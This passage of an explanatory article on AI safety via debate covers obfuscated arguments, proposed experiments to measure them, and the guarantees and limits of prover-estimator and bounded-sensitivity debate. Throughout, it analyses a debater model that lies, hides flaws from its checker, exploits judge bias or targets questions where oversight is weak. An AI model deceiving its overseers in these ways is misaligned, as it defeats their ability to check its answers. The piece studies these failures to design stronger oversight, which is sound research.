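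Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale, but this is hard to accept because their listed limitations include small models, shallow debates and noisy verdicts from the models that checked the final subclaims. A model playing Alice that can't divide a claim coherently also can't hide a flaw in the division. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they did not build a set of arguments with hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. They recommend testing for obfuscation only once the training works.

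### Knowing that an answer is wrong

Elasky and colleagues, who didn't train their models, had a strong model write a computer program or solve a visual puzzle. A critic based on the same model agreed or disagreed with the result, and a weaker model then judged it. The researchers scored both the critic and the judge on how well they recognised right and wrong answers, a measurement that a count of obfuscated arguments would need.

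Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of the five pairs of models and had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues call this explanation a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. Their score measures whether a critic can tell that an answer is wrong, but not whether it can find the mistake.

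In programming, the critic may not need to find the error, because an input on which the program fails is enough to prove the program wrong. Similarly, Fermat's calculation in the debate about RSA-2048 shows that the number is composite without revealing its factors. Good results on programming questions may therefore not carry over to subjects that have no equivalent of a failing input.

A critic that finds the mistake can still fail to convince the judge. In Arcadia Alignment's experiments, the critic had no private space to think. It often announced several flaws and found that each was a false alarm before reaching a real one. Arcadia Alignment observes that by then the judge had good reason to distrust it.

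### Flawed proofs that nobody planted

Written proofs leave more room for mistakes than the short answers in these debates, and models already produce many flawed proofs without being told to deceive. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examined more than 1,700 incorrect solutions by language models. The model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem in only 114 of them, and OpenAI's o3 wrote 109 of those.

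*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) closely examines eight faulty proofs. In every one, the rest of the proof relied on a premise that the model hadn't justified, though the surrounding text read fluently. The bridge example is difficult because it likewise has a small number of errors inside a mostly sound argument, but a proof of a few pages has far fewer places to look for them than an argument with a thousand steps.

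Researchers could give proofs with known errors to a copy of the model that wrote them, with the same computing budget, and measure how often it finds the error. This test would be useful, but it can't measure the rate of obfuscated arguments because it includes only errors that somebody found. If a flaw was hidden well enough, the graders will have marked the proof as correct. To count flaws that nobody finds, researchers need another way to know they exist, such as a false conclusion. If Alice argues that a number is prime and it isn't, her argument has a flaw even if nobody finds it.

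### Why small experiments would miss the problem

In an exchange under Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving thought that studies since 2018 had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. As a result, he said, too little experimental work had gone into the details of the problem. He hoped for more experiments with people and for datasets built to probe obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who had to be right almost every time. Irving said he had recently pointed to this high standard as a difference between her experiments and some of the later ones.

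Carro and colleagues' experiment shows the difference between the two standards. They had Claude Opus 4.5 debate both sides of questions about little-known technologies, and each human judge read one debate. Judges were right 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards, a statistically significant improvement. By Barnes's standard, debate failed, because the judges were still wrong 42 percent of the time. But the debaters had only three turns of up to 100 words each, and many questions were about plain facts, such as whether supersonic airliners ever flew, so the errors probably came more from what the judges already believed than from flaws the honest debater couldn't find.

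Such a high rate of ordinary errors would make the effect of a small number of obfuscated arguments hard to detect. Suppose obfuscation adds 2 percentage points to the share of wrong verdicts. If judges otherwise err in 42 percent of debates, researchers need about 9,600 debates with obfuscation and 9,600 without it for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If well-trained judges otherwise err in 1 percent, about 760 of each kind are enough. With so few errors, the researchers can also read every failed debate and work out what went wrong.

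Model judges are cheaper than people, but they add their own noise. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, though that drop was not quite statistically significant. A researcher who saw only the second result might attribute it to an obfuscating debater, when it could be due to a weakness of that judge or to chance.

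### An experiment to measure the rate

For a direct measurement, researchers would draw a fixed set of questions whose answers they know from a stated distribution μ, and set some aside until training is over. On each question, they would assign Alice a false answer and reward her for defending it successfully. The assignment matters because Kenton and colleagues' Alice stopped lying when telling the truth was rewarded more. The 2024 reading-comprehension experiments did assign sides, and their debaters had to defend wrong answers about half the time.

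Bob would be a copy of the same model as Alice, with the same computing budget. Before the debate, the researchers would ask him which answer he believes. They would then train him to name the first false step or subclaim in Alice's argument, and a referee with the correct answer and much more time would check his choice. Bob would be allowed to name only one, because otherwise he could score well by objecting to everything. Some of the arguments should be sound arguments for true answers, so the researchers can measure how often he raises a false alarm.

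Irving told another commenter on his post with Brown-Cohen that if Bob can read Alice's private reasoning and is similar to her, she shouldn't be able to hide any of her knowledge from him. The researchers could therefore run Bob twice, with and without access to her reasoning, and sort the debates as follows.

| What Bob does | What probably happened |
|---|---|
| He believes the false answer and finds no flaw | The question was too hard for him |
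| He names the flaw, but the judge sides with Alice | Judge hacking or ordinary persuasion |
| He knows the answer is false, but finds the flaw only after reading Alice's reasoning | Alice knew about the flaw and concealed it |
| He knows the answer is false and can't find the flaw either way | An obfuscated argument |

The researchers should report the share of questions in the last row as the rate. They should also repeat the search with ten times Bob's budget. More time was enough to expose the lie in Brown-Cohen's delivery route example, but it would not be enough to refute an argument about the factors of RSA-2048.

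Finding no obfuscated arguments could mean that they are rare, or that Alice never learned to make them. To tell these apart, the researchers could include some questions about the factors of large numbers, where obfuscated arguments certainly exist. If Alice hasn't learned to make them there by the end of training, her failure on the other questions is only weak evidence that they are rare. If she has, finding none on 300 independent questions would put the rate below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, for this Alice and this distribution. Finding none on 28 questions, the number in Arcadia Alignment's main experiment, would only put it below about 10 percent. If the rate is still rising when training stops, it is a lower bound, because a better-trained Alice would presumably make more obfuscated arguments.

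The computing need not be expensive, since Wells and colleagues estimated about $250 for one of their training runs. Larger models would cost far more, and the expert referees might cost more still. Finding suitable questions would be harder, because people most want to use debate where nobody knows the answer yet. Researchers could get closer to those cases by using theorems and experimental results published after the model's training data ends, which the debaters can't have memorised and the referees can look up.

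## Prover-estimator debate: a guarantee on average over questions

One way to stop a debater from hiding a flaw is to make her write out her whole argument. In the recursive debates of 2020, Alice only had to spell out the branches that came up, so the flaw could be in a part that nobody examined. In doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, the debaters have to write out the complete argument in steps small enough for a person to judge.

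Their example is a language model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right. But having lawyers read every draft during training would be far too expensive. Instead, Alice writes out her reasoning in full, Bob checks it by predicting what a person would say about each step, and the judge rules on a disputed step. The number of human judgements does not grow with the length of the contract. People take part only during training, and afterwards Alice's output stands unless Bob points out a flaw.

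Obfuscation doesn't work in doubly-efficient debate because Bob has time to check every step, and each step is easy. But the argument can be very long. Suppose an argument splits every claim into ten subclaims, six times over, ending in a million small steps. In a recursive debate, Alice would state only the 60 subclaims along one path. In doubly-efficient debate, she has to write out all million steps, and Bob has to go through them. For a large change to a program, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2025, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Doubly-efficient debate also doesn't help with things a model knows but can't set out in steps that a person could check.

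Prover-estimator debate, proposed in the same paper, again follows a single path. It deals with obfuscation by changing Bob's role.

### One round in numbers

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. Alice first states her answer, and Bob gives a probability that the claim under debate is true. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
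2. She splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, which together imply a new probability for the current claim. If the new figure differs from his old one in the direction Alice named, she wins points from him in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she pays him.
4. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim for the next round.

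In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and this verdict replaces Bob's new figure. The stakes grow by a large fixed factor every round. (The actual rules draw random answers from Bob's probabilities to calculate the points, so the figures below are averages.)

Suppose the claim is that a website will handle the traffic from a sale, and both debaters accept that this is true if at least two of three load tests succeed. The claim is true, and Alice says so. Bob lies and gives it a 30 percent probability. Alice says this is too low and offers three subclaims, one for the success of each test.

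If Bob now tells the truth and gives each test a 90 percent chance of success, treating the tests as unrelated, the chance that at least two succeed is 97.2 percent. That is 67.2 percentage points above his first figure, so Alice wins about 0.67 points if the round is worth one point. To avoid losing those points, Bob has to keep lying. If he gives each test 36.3 percent, the chance that at least two succeed is again about 30 percent, and no points change hands. Alice then picks a test that she knows succeeded and says that 36.3 percent is too low. If the next round is the last and is worth 100 points, a person looks up the result of the test and Alice wins 63.7 points.

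Bob can delay his penalty but can't avoid it. Either he returns to the truth in some round or the debate reaches the human judge, and by then the stakes are high enough to outweigh everything Alice lost earlier.

The proof treats the human judge's verdict as the truth. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post about the protocol, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people consistently rated gloomy-sounding claims as improbable. He expected Alice to be able to exploit such a bias whatever Bob did, because she writes the subclaims and chooses among them. Irving agreed that systematic human error was a big issue that needed more work.

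### Why Bob doesn't have to find the flaw

Suppose that in the debate about RSA-2048, Alice divides the numbers up to its square root into 1,000 intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one does, but neither debater has any idea which.

As estimator, Bob can report what he knows instead of picking an interval to dispute. He knows from Fermat's calculation that the number is composite, so he gives Alice's main claim a probability of zero. For the intervals, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one, so each subclaim gets 99.9 percent. The probability that all the subclaims are true is still zero, which matches the probability he gave the main claim, so Alice wins nothing in this round.

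Alice now has to choose an interval and say whether Bob's estimate for it is too low or too high. If she says that 99.9 percent is too low, she wins 0.001 of the stake 999 times in 1,000 and loses 0.999 of it the other time, so her average gain is zero. It is also zero if she says the estimate is too high. She can't do better because she doesn't know which intervals contain a factor, the same ignorance that used to protect her lie. Splitting the interval into 1,000 smaller ones doesn't help, because Bob gives each of those a one-in-a-million chance of containing a factor, and she can't improve on that estimate either.

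Bob has to estimate how the subclaims depend on each other as well as how likely each one is. If he treated the 1,000 intervals as independent, his figures would imply a 37 percent chance that none contained a factor, and Alice would score points because this contradicts his estimate of zero. In the general protocol, he needs a probability for every combination of answers, and q true-or-false subclaims have 2^q combinations.

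### Building Bob against a fixed Alice

Bob's best strategy is less obvious when Alice knows something about where her mistakes are. Suppose she writes programs, and Bob says that every function has a 3 percent chance of being wrong. This is correct on average, but Alice has noticed that functions longer than 200 lines are wrong 10 percent of the time and shorter ones 1 percent of the time. She picks a long function, says that Bob is too confident in it, and wins 0.07 of the stake on average.

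Bob can fix this by giving long functions a 10 percent chance of being wrong and short ones 1 percent. He still can't tell which functions are wrong, but if length is Alice's only clue, she can't do any better than he does, and her winnings fall to zero.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues generalized this remedy. They fix Alice's strategy and the question distribution μ, and begin with a Bob who assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. They then look for a test that distinguishes answers drawn from Bob's probabilities from the true answers. A test is a small program that may query Alice, and it succeeds if its average result over questions drawn from μ differs by at least δ between the two. If a test succeeds, they shift Bob's probabilities slightly in the direction it indicates and search again.

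This procedure is a form of online gradient descent, and a standard theorem about that method limits the number of corrections to roughly 2^q/δ². When no test succeeds any more, Alice can't distinguish Bob's probabilities from the truth, on average over μ. The finished Bob is in effect a program that applies all the corrections in order, consulting Alice as it goes and using her own answers against her. The procedure has to run separately for each round, because the subclaims in later rounds depend on what both debaters did in earlier ones.

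The construction proves that a good enough Bob exists and shows how large he needs to be. Nobody could carry it out, since checking Bob against the true answers requires having them, so training would have to find him. In the comments on the post, Jacob Pfau wondered whether the existence of such a Bob might be too weak a result to matter in practice.

His size is at most proportional to

q · 2^(2q) · n · d² / η²,

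where n is the length of the question, d is the number of rounds, and η is the average number of points by which Alice may beat the theorem's target. This counts the gates in a circuit, each of which may consult Alice. If q is fixed, the formula grows only polynomially with n, and in that sense Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's. But the factor 2^(2q) is about a million for 10 subclaims and a trillion for 20.

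The protocol also needs many subclaims per round to save much work. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare the full argument, which has q^d steps, with an implicit search of about (1/ε)^d steps, where ε is the size of error in Bob's probabilities that the argument can tolerate. For a search of n steps to settle an argument of n² steps, q has to be about 1/ε². If ε is 10 percent, that means 100 subclaims a round, which makes 2^(2q) about 10^60. This factor counts as a constant in the theorem because it doesn't depend on n, but no real Bob could be nearly that large. He would have to do well by learning regularities like the one about long functions, and the theorem doesn't show that he can.

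### Stable arguments and the corrected definition

A dishonest Bob can also use the tactic from the RSA-2048 debate. Suppose Alice has a correct proof with 1,000 steps, all of which have to hold. Bob says that exactly one step is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He gives each step a 99.9 percent chance of being right. Alice knows that every step is right, but whichever one she picks, Bob is off by only 0.1 percentage points, so she can win only 0.001 of the stake.

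For this reason, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, whose conclusion can't change much when the probabilities of its subclaims are slightly wrong. Brown-Cohen and Irving emphasise that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because without it Alice may be unable to win with the truth but still can't profit, on average, from a lie. Barnes replied that the condition rules out any proof in which every step has to be correct, and that she didn't think the protocol solved the examples she and Christiano had used to introduce the problem.

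The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the definition in July 2026. In the original definition, the subclaims are ordered, and Bob's probability for each one can depend on the answers to the earlier ones. An argument is stable under this definition if the probability of the conclusion is off by less than ρε whenever all of Bob's probabilities are within ε of the truth for every possible set of earlier answers. ρ is less than 1, so errors must shrink between the subclaims and the conclusion.

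This definition overlooks coordinated errors. Suppose a bridge design has to meet 50 requirements, and engineers check each one with five tests and go by the majority. The design passes all 250 tests. If Bob gives every test a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and treats their errors as unrelated, the chance that most of the tests for some requirement are wrong is only about 0.4 percent. By the original definition, the argument is stable. But Bob could say that the design fails exactly one requirement, that he has no idea which, and that all five tests for that requirement are wrong together. Each test still has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, but his conclusion about the design is now completely wrong.

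Under the original definition, this wasn't a small error. Once one test of a requirement has failed, Bob is certain that the next one has too, and that certainty is far from the truth. A rule that let Alice challenge him on it would also punish an honest Bob. Suppose exactly one of two subclaims is true and neither debater knows which. Bob correctly gives the first a probability of 50 percent. If the random draw then makes the first true, he has to give the second a probability of zero. Alice could pick the second and say that zero is too low. Half the time she would win the whole stake, and otherwise she would lose nothing, although Bob had made no mistake.

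It therefore makes sense to measure the error in each subclaim's overall probability and to let Bob coordinate his errors. Measured this way, errors can't be guaranteed to shrink from the subclaims to the conclusion. Bob can say that there is a 98 percent chance that every subclaim is true and a 2 percent chance that every one is false, which puts him off by two percentage points on each subclaim and also on the conclusion. So ρ has to be at least 1. For the bridge, ρ is at least 50, since errors of two points on the subclaims can shift the conclusion by 100. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes stability as equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, an older measure from complexity theory that counts coordinated errors.

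The correction also undermines the first version's proof that a stable argument exists whenever there is enough independent evidence for every human judgement involved. That proof built arguments like the one about the bridge, with many requirements that all had to hold and a majority vote on each. Such arguments are not stable once coordinated errors count.

### Where the average enters

The soundness theorem says that for every strategy A that Alice can use, there is a strategy for Bob, no larger than the formula above allows, such that

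E[V(x)] ≤ P[A(x) is correct] / n + η,

where both the expectation E and the probability P are taken over questions x drawn from μ. V(x) is the number of points Alice wins on question x, and a negative V(x) means that she loses points. The term 1/n comes from a small prize at the start of the debate, which Alice receives if her answer matches an answer drawn at random using Bob's first probability. On average, this prize pays her for being right, and everything else that she wins adds at most η.

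The completeness theorem guarantees that if Alice has a stable argument for the truth and can correctly answer every subclaim in it, she can earn an average of at least (1 − ε)/n on that question, however large and clever Bob is. So an honest Alice earns about one prize per question, while Bob can keep a dishonest Alice from averaging much more than one prize per question she answers correctly.

Both sides of the soundness inequality are averages over μ, so it gives no guarantee for an individual question, or for a kind of question too rare under μ to affect the average.

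Suppose the debaters train on 10,000 questions. On 100 of them, or 1 percent, Alice can give a false answer and hide the flaw where neither debater can find it. She tells the truth on the other 9,900. Suppose also that η is 1 percent of a prize, about as small as the equilibrium theorem below requires when ε is 1 percent. The theorem then limits her to 9,900 prizes for her correct answers plus 100 for the slack, or 10,000 in all. If she earns one prize for each true answer, she can also earn one for each lie without exceeding the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out her lying on all 100 obfuscated questions and earning as much as she would by being honest.

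That doesn't mean she will. In the RSA-2048 debate, Bob had an excellent strategy for the kind of question on which Alice could hide a flaw. But if Bob's probabilities are badly wrong on 1 percent of questions, the error barely changes the average over all of them, so the theorem can't rule it out. Dividing η by 100 would limit Alice to about 0.01 prizes per lie, but it would also allow Bob to be 10,000 times as large, because the bound on his size contains 1/η².

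Now suppose that training ends and users start asking different questions, so that 5,000 of the next 10,000 are of the obfuscated kind. The debaters haven't changed, so if Bob was weak on this kind of question when it was rare in training, he is now weak on half the questions people ask. Alice lies on all 5,000, so half of her 10,000 answers are wrong. This doesn't violate the theorem, because it covers only questions drawn from μ, and these come from a different distribution.

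The theorem also applies to the new distribution, but it guarantees a different Bob. Against him, the same Alice could earn at most 5,000 prizes for her correct answers and 100 from the slack, which is about 0.02 prizes per lie. If stable arguments for the truth exist, she could earn at least 9,900 by always being honest. Training on the new questions could therefore restore her incentive to tell the truth, but someone first has to notice that the questions have changed. If an adversary chooses the questions after seeing which ones Bob handles badly, each round of retraining covers only the questions the adversary has used so far.

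### Points, verdicts and wrong answers

Limiting Alice's average payoff doesn't by itself limit the number of debates in which she gains by lying, because her losses in some debates can offset her gains in others. If n is 1,000, the prize for a correct answer is 0.001 points, while the last round can be worth a whole point. Suppose Alice lies in all 10,000 debates, wins a point in half of them and loses a point in the other half. Her average payoff is zero, which satisfies the theorem, even though she was rewarded for lying in 5,000 debates.

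Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they don't prove the judge can tell which debater is right on every question, and they describe the payoff as imperfectly correlated with correctness. The result of a single debate is therefore useful as a training signal but isn't a reliable ruling on the answer. If someone used the protocol to check one important claim, the theorem wouldn't justify trusting Alice because she won.

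The equilibrium theorem does limit the number of wrong answers. If Alice's strategy earns her nearly as much as any other could, given that Bob responds well to each, she answers less than a fraction 5ε of the questions wrongly (4ε in the first version of the paper). When ε is 1 percent, that is less than 5 percent of the questions.

The proof compares Alice's strategy with an honest one. Suppose she answers 10 percent of questions wrongly. A good Bob can limit her to about 0.91 prizes per question, including 0.01 for slack, while an honest strategy would earn her more than 0.98. She would gain by switching, so she wasn't in equilibrium. Once she is wrong on only a few percent of questions, the difference is smaller than the proof's allowances, and she may have no reason to improve further.

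The limit applies to her total errors and doesn't restrict which questions she gets wrong. In the example with 10,000 questions, she could be wrong about all 100 lies and still be within the 5 percent limit.

The equilibrium theorem also requires that, on nearly every question drawn from μ, an honest Alice has a stable argument and knows the answers to all its subclaims. Each of these two conditions may fail on at most a fraction ε/4n of questions, which is one in 400,000 when n is 1,000 and ε is 1 percent. The fraction has to be this small because an honest Alice could lose a whole point on a single exception, as much as she gains by telling the truth on 1,000 ordinary questions. If the truth had no stable argument on the obfuscated 1 percent of questions, rather than Alice merely having the option of lying on them, the 5ε limit wouldn't apply.

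### Alice commits first

The order of the words "for every Alice, there is a Bob" matters for training, because Bob's strategy in prover-estimator debate depends on Alice's. The construction corrects whatever errors a particular Alice can detect, so an Alice who can detect different errors needs a different Bob. In doubly-efficient debate, by contrast, one honest Bob can succeed against every possible Alice.

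Game theorists call the matching solution a Stackelberg equilibrium. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy. The other, the follower, sees it and responds as well as possible. In equilibrium, the leader has chosen the strategy that works best for her given the follower's response. Alice has to lead here because nobody can construct Bob until her strategy is fixed. She can do this safely because an honest Alice with stable arguments does well against any Bob, even one who knows exactly how she plays.

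The long-function example shows what could go wrong if training ignores this order. Bob has learned that long functions are wrong 10 percent of the time and short ones 1 percent of the time. Alice then changes her strategy so that short functions are wrong 10 percent of the time. Until Bob catches up, she can pick short functions, say that he is too confident, and win 0.09 of the stake on average. When he catches up, she can switch back. If both debaters learn at the same speed, training may reward Alice for being unpredictable, whether or not she is right. If Bob fully adjusts to each change in Alice's strategy before it is scored, she gains nothing by switching.

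Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend training methods that converge to an equilibrium with Alice as leader. They add that developers can tell from her average payoff whether training has worked. She should earn close to the full prize if honest, stable arguments are available, and less than a known threshold if they aren't. This check depends on Bob having learned to respond well, because a lying Alice can earn at least as much as an honest one against a weak Bob.

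They also estimate how many debates training would need to produce a useful signal. In the old recursive debate, if the full argument has n^c steps and Bob picks subclaims at random, he needs about n^c debates to catch one lie. In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice's average payoff differs from a dishonest Alice's by about 1/n, which they take to mean that about n debates are enough. If n is 1,000 and c is 3, prover-estimator debate would need about a thousand debates instead of a billion.

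Guan and Hou updated Bob more often than Alice to respect this order of play. They also scored his probabilities against stronger models' verdicts on the subclaims, which is an advantage the theory doesn't assume. Developers wouldn't have such verdicts on questions too hard for anyone to check. Bob still hardly learned anything, so Alice never faced the well-trained opponent that the theorem requires. The experiment is therefore little evidence about whether the theorem's incentives would work.

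Li and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the 2025 protocol, regard the dependence on Alice's strategy as a weakness. They call such a guarantee technically much weaker than one in which honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning that each debater does best by being honest whatever the other does. They also consider dominant strategies much more stable and tractable to train for. That seems plausible, since an honest Bob would no longer have to adapt as Alice's strategy changes, but they ran no training experiments to compare the two kinds of guarantee.

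In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues said they believed the analysis had to be on average over questions, and left making this precise as an open problem. Li and colleagues have since found a protocol that covers the same class of problems, with a guarantee that holds for each question separately.

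## Debate with bounded sensitivity: a guarantee for each question

Bounded-sensitivity debate, which Li and colleagues proposed in 2026, accepts an argument only if many of its claims would have to be false for its conclusion to be false. If the conclusion is false, a few random checks will therefore probably find a false claim, even if nobody knows where the mistakes are. The method's guarantee holds for every question separately, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds on average over a question distribution μ.

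### Ninety-nine papers

The running example in Li and colleagues' paper is an AI agent that does social science research. Its work would be hard for a person to check, partly because nobody writes down every rule of good research. For example, the agent shouldn't calculate hundreds of statistics about different subgroups and then report the most surprising one.

Suppose Alice is this agent, and she claims that a statistical assumption in her paper is justified. Everyone agrees that it is justified if most of the 99 published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each paper gives one subclaim, that the paper is correct and supports the assumption. Alice says that 66 of the 99 subclaims are true.

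If the assumption is unjustified, at most 49 subclaims are true, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26 percent) of picking a false one, even if he has no idea which papers are bad.

If Alice instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad paper among the 50 would make her conclusion false. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure. The rules therefore let him object that her argument is too sensitive, and if he does, she loses immediately.

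Before the debate, the parties fix the number of rounds, d, and a limit on sensitivity, ρ. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q subclaims and says which are true. Her answers have to imply the answer she has already given for the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of this step. If it is above ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

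After the last round, a person judges the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer agrees with the person's.

### The linear program and its dual

Sensitivity here means fractional block sensitivity, which Li and colleagues took from the study of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute something. Let f be the rule that turns answers about the subclaims into an answer about the claim, such as a majority vote, and let z be Alice's list of answers. A set S of subclaims is sensitive if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity of f at z is

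max Σ w_S, summed over all sensitive sets S,

where no weight w_S is negative and, for each subclaim, the weights of the sets that contain it add up to at most 1.

If we divide the weights by their total, we get the probability that each subclaim is false in a dishonest story about where Alice went wrong. When the sensitivity is 50, a debater can claim that her conclusion is certainly false while giving each subclaim only a 1 in 50 chance of being false, and a higher sensitivity allows an even smaller chance.

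This is a linear program, meaning that it maximises a sum subject to limits that are also sums. Every linear program has a second one, its dual, with the same optimal value. Here the dual is

min Σ t_i, summed over all subclaims i,

where no t_i is negative and, in every sensitive set, the t_i add up to at least 1. The dual tells Bob how to search. He picks subclaim i with a probability equal to t_i divided by the total.

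When 66 of 99 papers support Alice, a set is sensitive only if it includes at least 17 of the 66. Bob can give each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues get 4 because they use the exact fractions two thirds and one half. When 50 papers support her, any one of them forms a sensitive set on its own, so each needs a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 50. If her claim required all 99 papers to support it, the sensitivity would be 99.

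The weights can differ between subclaims. Suppose a website can handle a sale if its hosting contract allows the extra traffic and at least two of three load tests succeed, and Alice says that all four subclaims are true. An error about the contract is enough to overturn her conclusion, so the contract gets a weight of 1. It takes errors about two tests to do the same, so each test gets a weight of 1/2. The total is 2.5, so Bob checks the contract 40 percent of the time and each test 20 percent of the time. Whether Alice is wrong about the contract or about two of the tests, he has a 40 percent chance of picking a false subclaim.

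With q subclaims there can be almost 2^q sensitive sets, so the calculation could be slow for a complicated rule. For a majority vote, symmetry gives the answer immediately.

### The chance of catching a lie

Suppose Alice's answer to the current claim is wrong, and let S be the set of subclaims she also answers wrongly. Her answers imply her wrong conclusion, because otherwise she would have failed the first check. Reversing her answers in S gives the true answers, which imply the true conclusion, so S is a sensitive set.

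Bob's weights in S therefore add up to at least 1. All his weights together add up to at most ρ, because otherwise Alice would have failed the second check. His chance of picking a subclaim in S is at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is wrong about the new current claim as well, and the same reasoning applies to the next round. After d rounds, the chance that she has failed a check or is still defending something false is at least

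(1/ρ)^d = ρ^(−d).

In the second case, the person at the end rules against her. The proof doesn't depend on μ, Alice's strategy or her computing power, and Bob doesn't need to know whether any subclaim is true.

An honest Alice always wins if every step of her argument has a sensitivity of at most ρ and she knows the answer to every subclaim, because she will have correctly answered whichever subclaim Bob picks. Bob can't lie about the sensitivity, since anyone can recalculate it.

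For example, suppose the debate has three levels. A vote among 99 papers settles the main claim, a vote among 99 pieces of evidence settles whether each paper is sound, and 99 more facts settle each piece of evidence. The complete argument has 99^3 = 970,299 leaves, and the debate visits one of them. If one debate isn't enough, the parties can hold more, and a single defeat shows that Alice lied.

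| Alice's claim at every level | Sensitivity ρ | ρ^3 | Debates for a 99 percent chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds are true, and a majority is enough | 4 | 64 | 293 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and a majority is enough | 50 | 125,000 | about 576,000 |
| All 99 are true, and all are necessary | 99 | 970,299 | about 4.5 million |

A judge who spends ten minutes on each debate would need about 49 hours for the first row and 85 years without a break for the last. The arguments are equally large, but in the second and third rows a single false leaf can overturn the conclusion. In the first row, with 66 of 99 true at each level, at least 17^3 = 4,913 leaves would have to be false to overturn it.

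Both the sensitivity and the number of rounds need a limit, so that Alice can't get around the sensitivity limit by splitting her argument into smaller steps. In the coin-flip recipe from 2020, each claim becomes two subclaims that both have to hold, so each step has a sensitivity of only 2, which passes if ρ is 4. But after ten rounds, Bob's chance of reaching the false leaf may be as low as 1 in 1,024 (2^10), which is no better than picking a leaf at random. With a thousand rounds, as in the debate about RSA-2048, he has practically no chance.

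Bob's role in this protocol is so simple that a second AI may seem unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally able models, one of them truthful, and instead study proofs with a single prover. One of their methods works when a conclusion stays the same no matter which small fraction ε of the human judgements behind it is wrong. Li and colleagues point out that the sensitivity is then at most about 1/ε, so their own protocol also suits such conclusions. The single-prover method needs a fixed description of the whole computation at the start, whereas Alice can build her argument as the debate goes on.

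### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also proved that about ρ^d checks are necessary if the only way to find out what a person would judge is to ask them. This holds even if Bob and the judge work as a team, see Alice's complete argument, question her as much as they like, and choose each check based on the earlier ones.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, Alice's conclusion is true. In the second, the answers to some sensitive set of leaves are reversed, so her conclusion is false, but she says exactly the same things. The team sees no difference between the two worlds until it checks a leaf in that set. If every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any way of choosing m checks there is some sensitive set that they hit with a probability of at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, the team needs

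m ≥ (1 − 2ε) · ρ^d.

For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 1 percent, this comes to 63 checks. The protocol needs 293 debates, each with one human judgement, for the same reliability, so it is within a factor of five of the best possible. For a fixed error rate, this factor doesn't grow with the size of the argument.

The bound includes Bob's checks as well as the judge's. Doubly-efficient debate needs only one ruling from the judge, but Bob first has to predict what a person would say about each of the q^d steps.

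The theorem also assumes that every leaf is a different question. If 99 subclaims all depended on the same fact, one check would settle them. More importantly, the theorem treats human judgement as a black box, so the team can't work out an answer without asking a human. The debate about RSA-2048 violates this assumption, because each leaf is a division that a computer can do, and Fermat's calculation proves, without checking any leaves, that at least one of Alice's is false.

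A famous result in complexity theory shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a weak judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, but the judge needs access to the code of the computation. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgement, since someone would have to read the code that implements it. Their protocol ignores Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, and they see more hope in making use of that ability.

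The lower bound relies on the black-box assumption, which fails if Bob can predict human judgements about a whole branch of an argument without working through its leaves. Barnes's example of primality testing suggests how this could happen, since a number theorist can recognise a false lemma without sampling. The bound therefore leaves open Barnes's hope for a protocol that trusts long arguments when the debaters would know where to look for a flaw.

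### What an adversary can still gain by choosing the question

In prover-estimator debate, Bob could be weak on a kind of question that was rare in training, and an adversary could then ask only questions of that kind. The soundness guarantee of bounded-sensitivity debate holds for each question, so an adversary gains nothing against it by choosing questions this way. With ρ = 4, d = 3 and 293 debates per question, a false answer survives at most 1 percent of the time, even if an adversary picks every question. Doubling the number of debates reduces this bound to 0.01 percent.

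The guarantee assumes that the person judging the last claim is always right. Suppose the judge is wrong about 1 percent of leaves at random. An honest Alice then has a 95 percent chance of losing at least one of her 293 debates, so a single defeat wouldn't prove that she lied. A liar would lose about 2.5 percent of debates and an honest Alice 1 percent, so the judge could usually tell them apart by counting defeats over roughly 1,500 debates. But if ρ^d is 970,299, lying might raise Alice's rate of defeat by only about one in a million, and a judge who errs 1 percent of the time couldn't realistically detect that.

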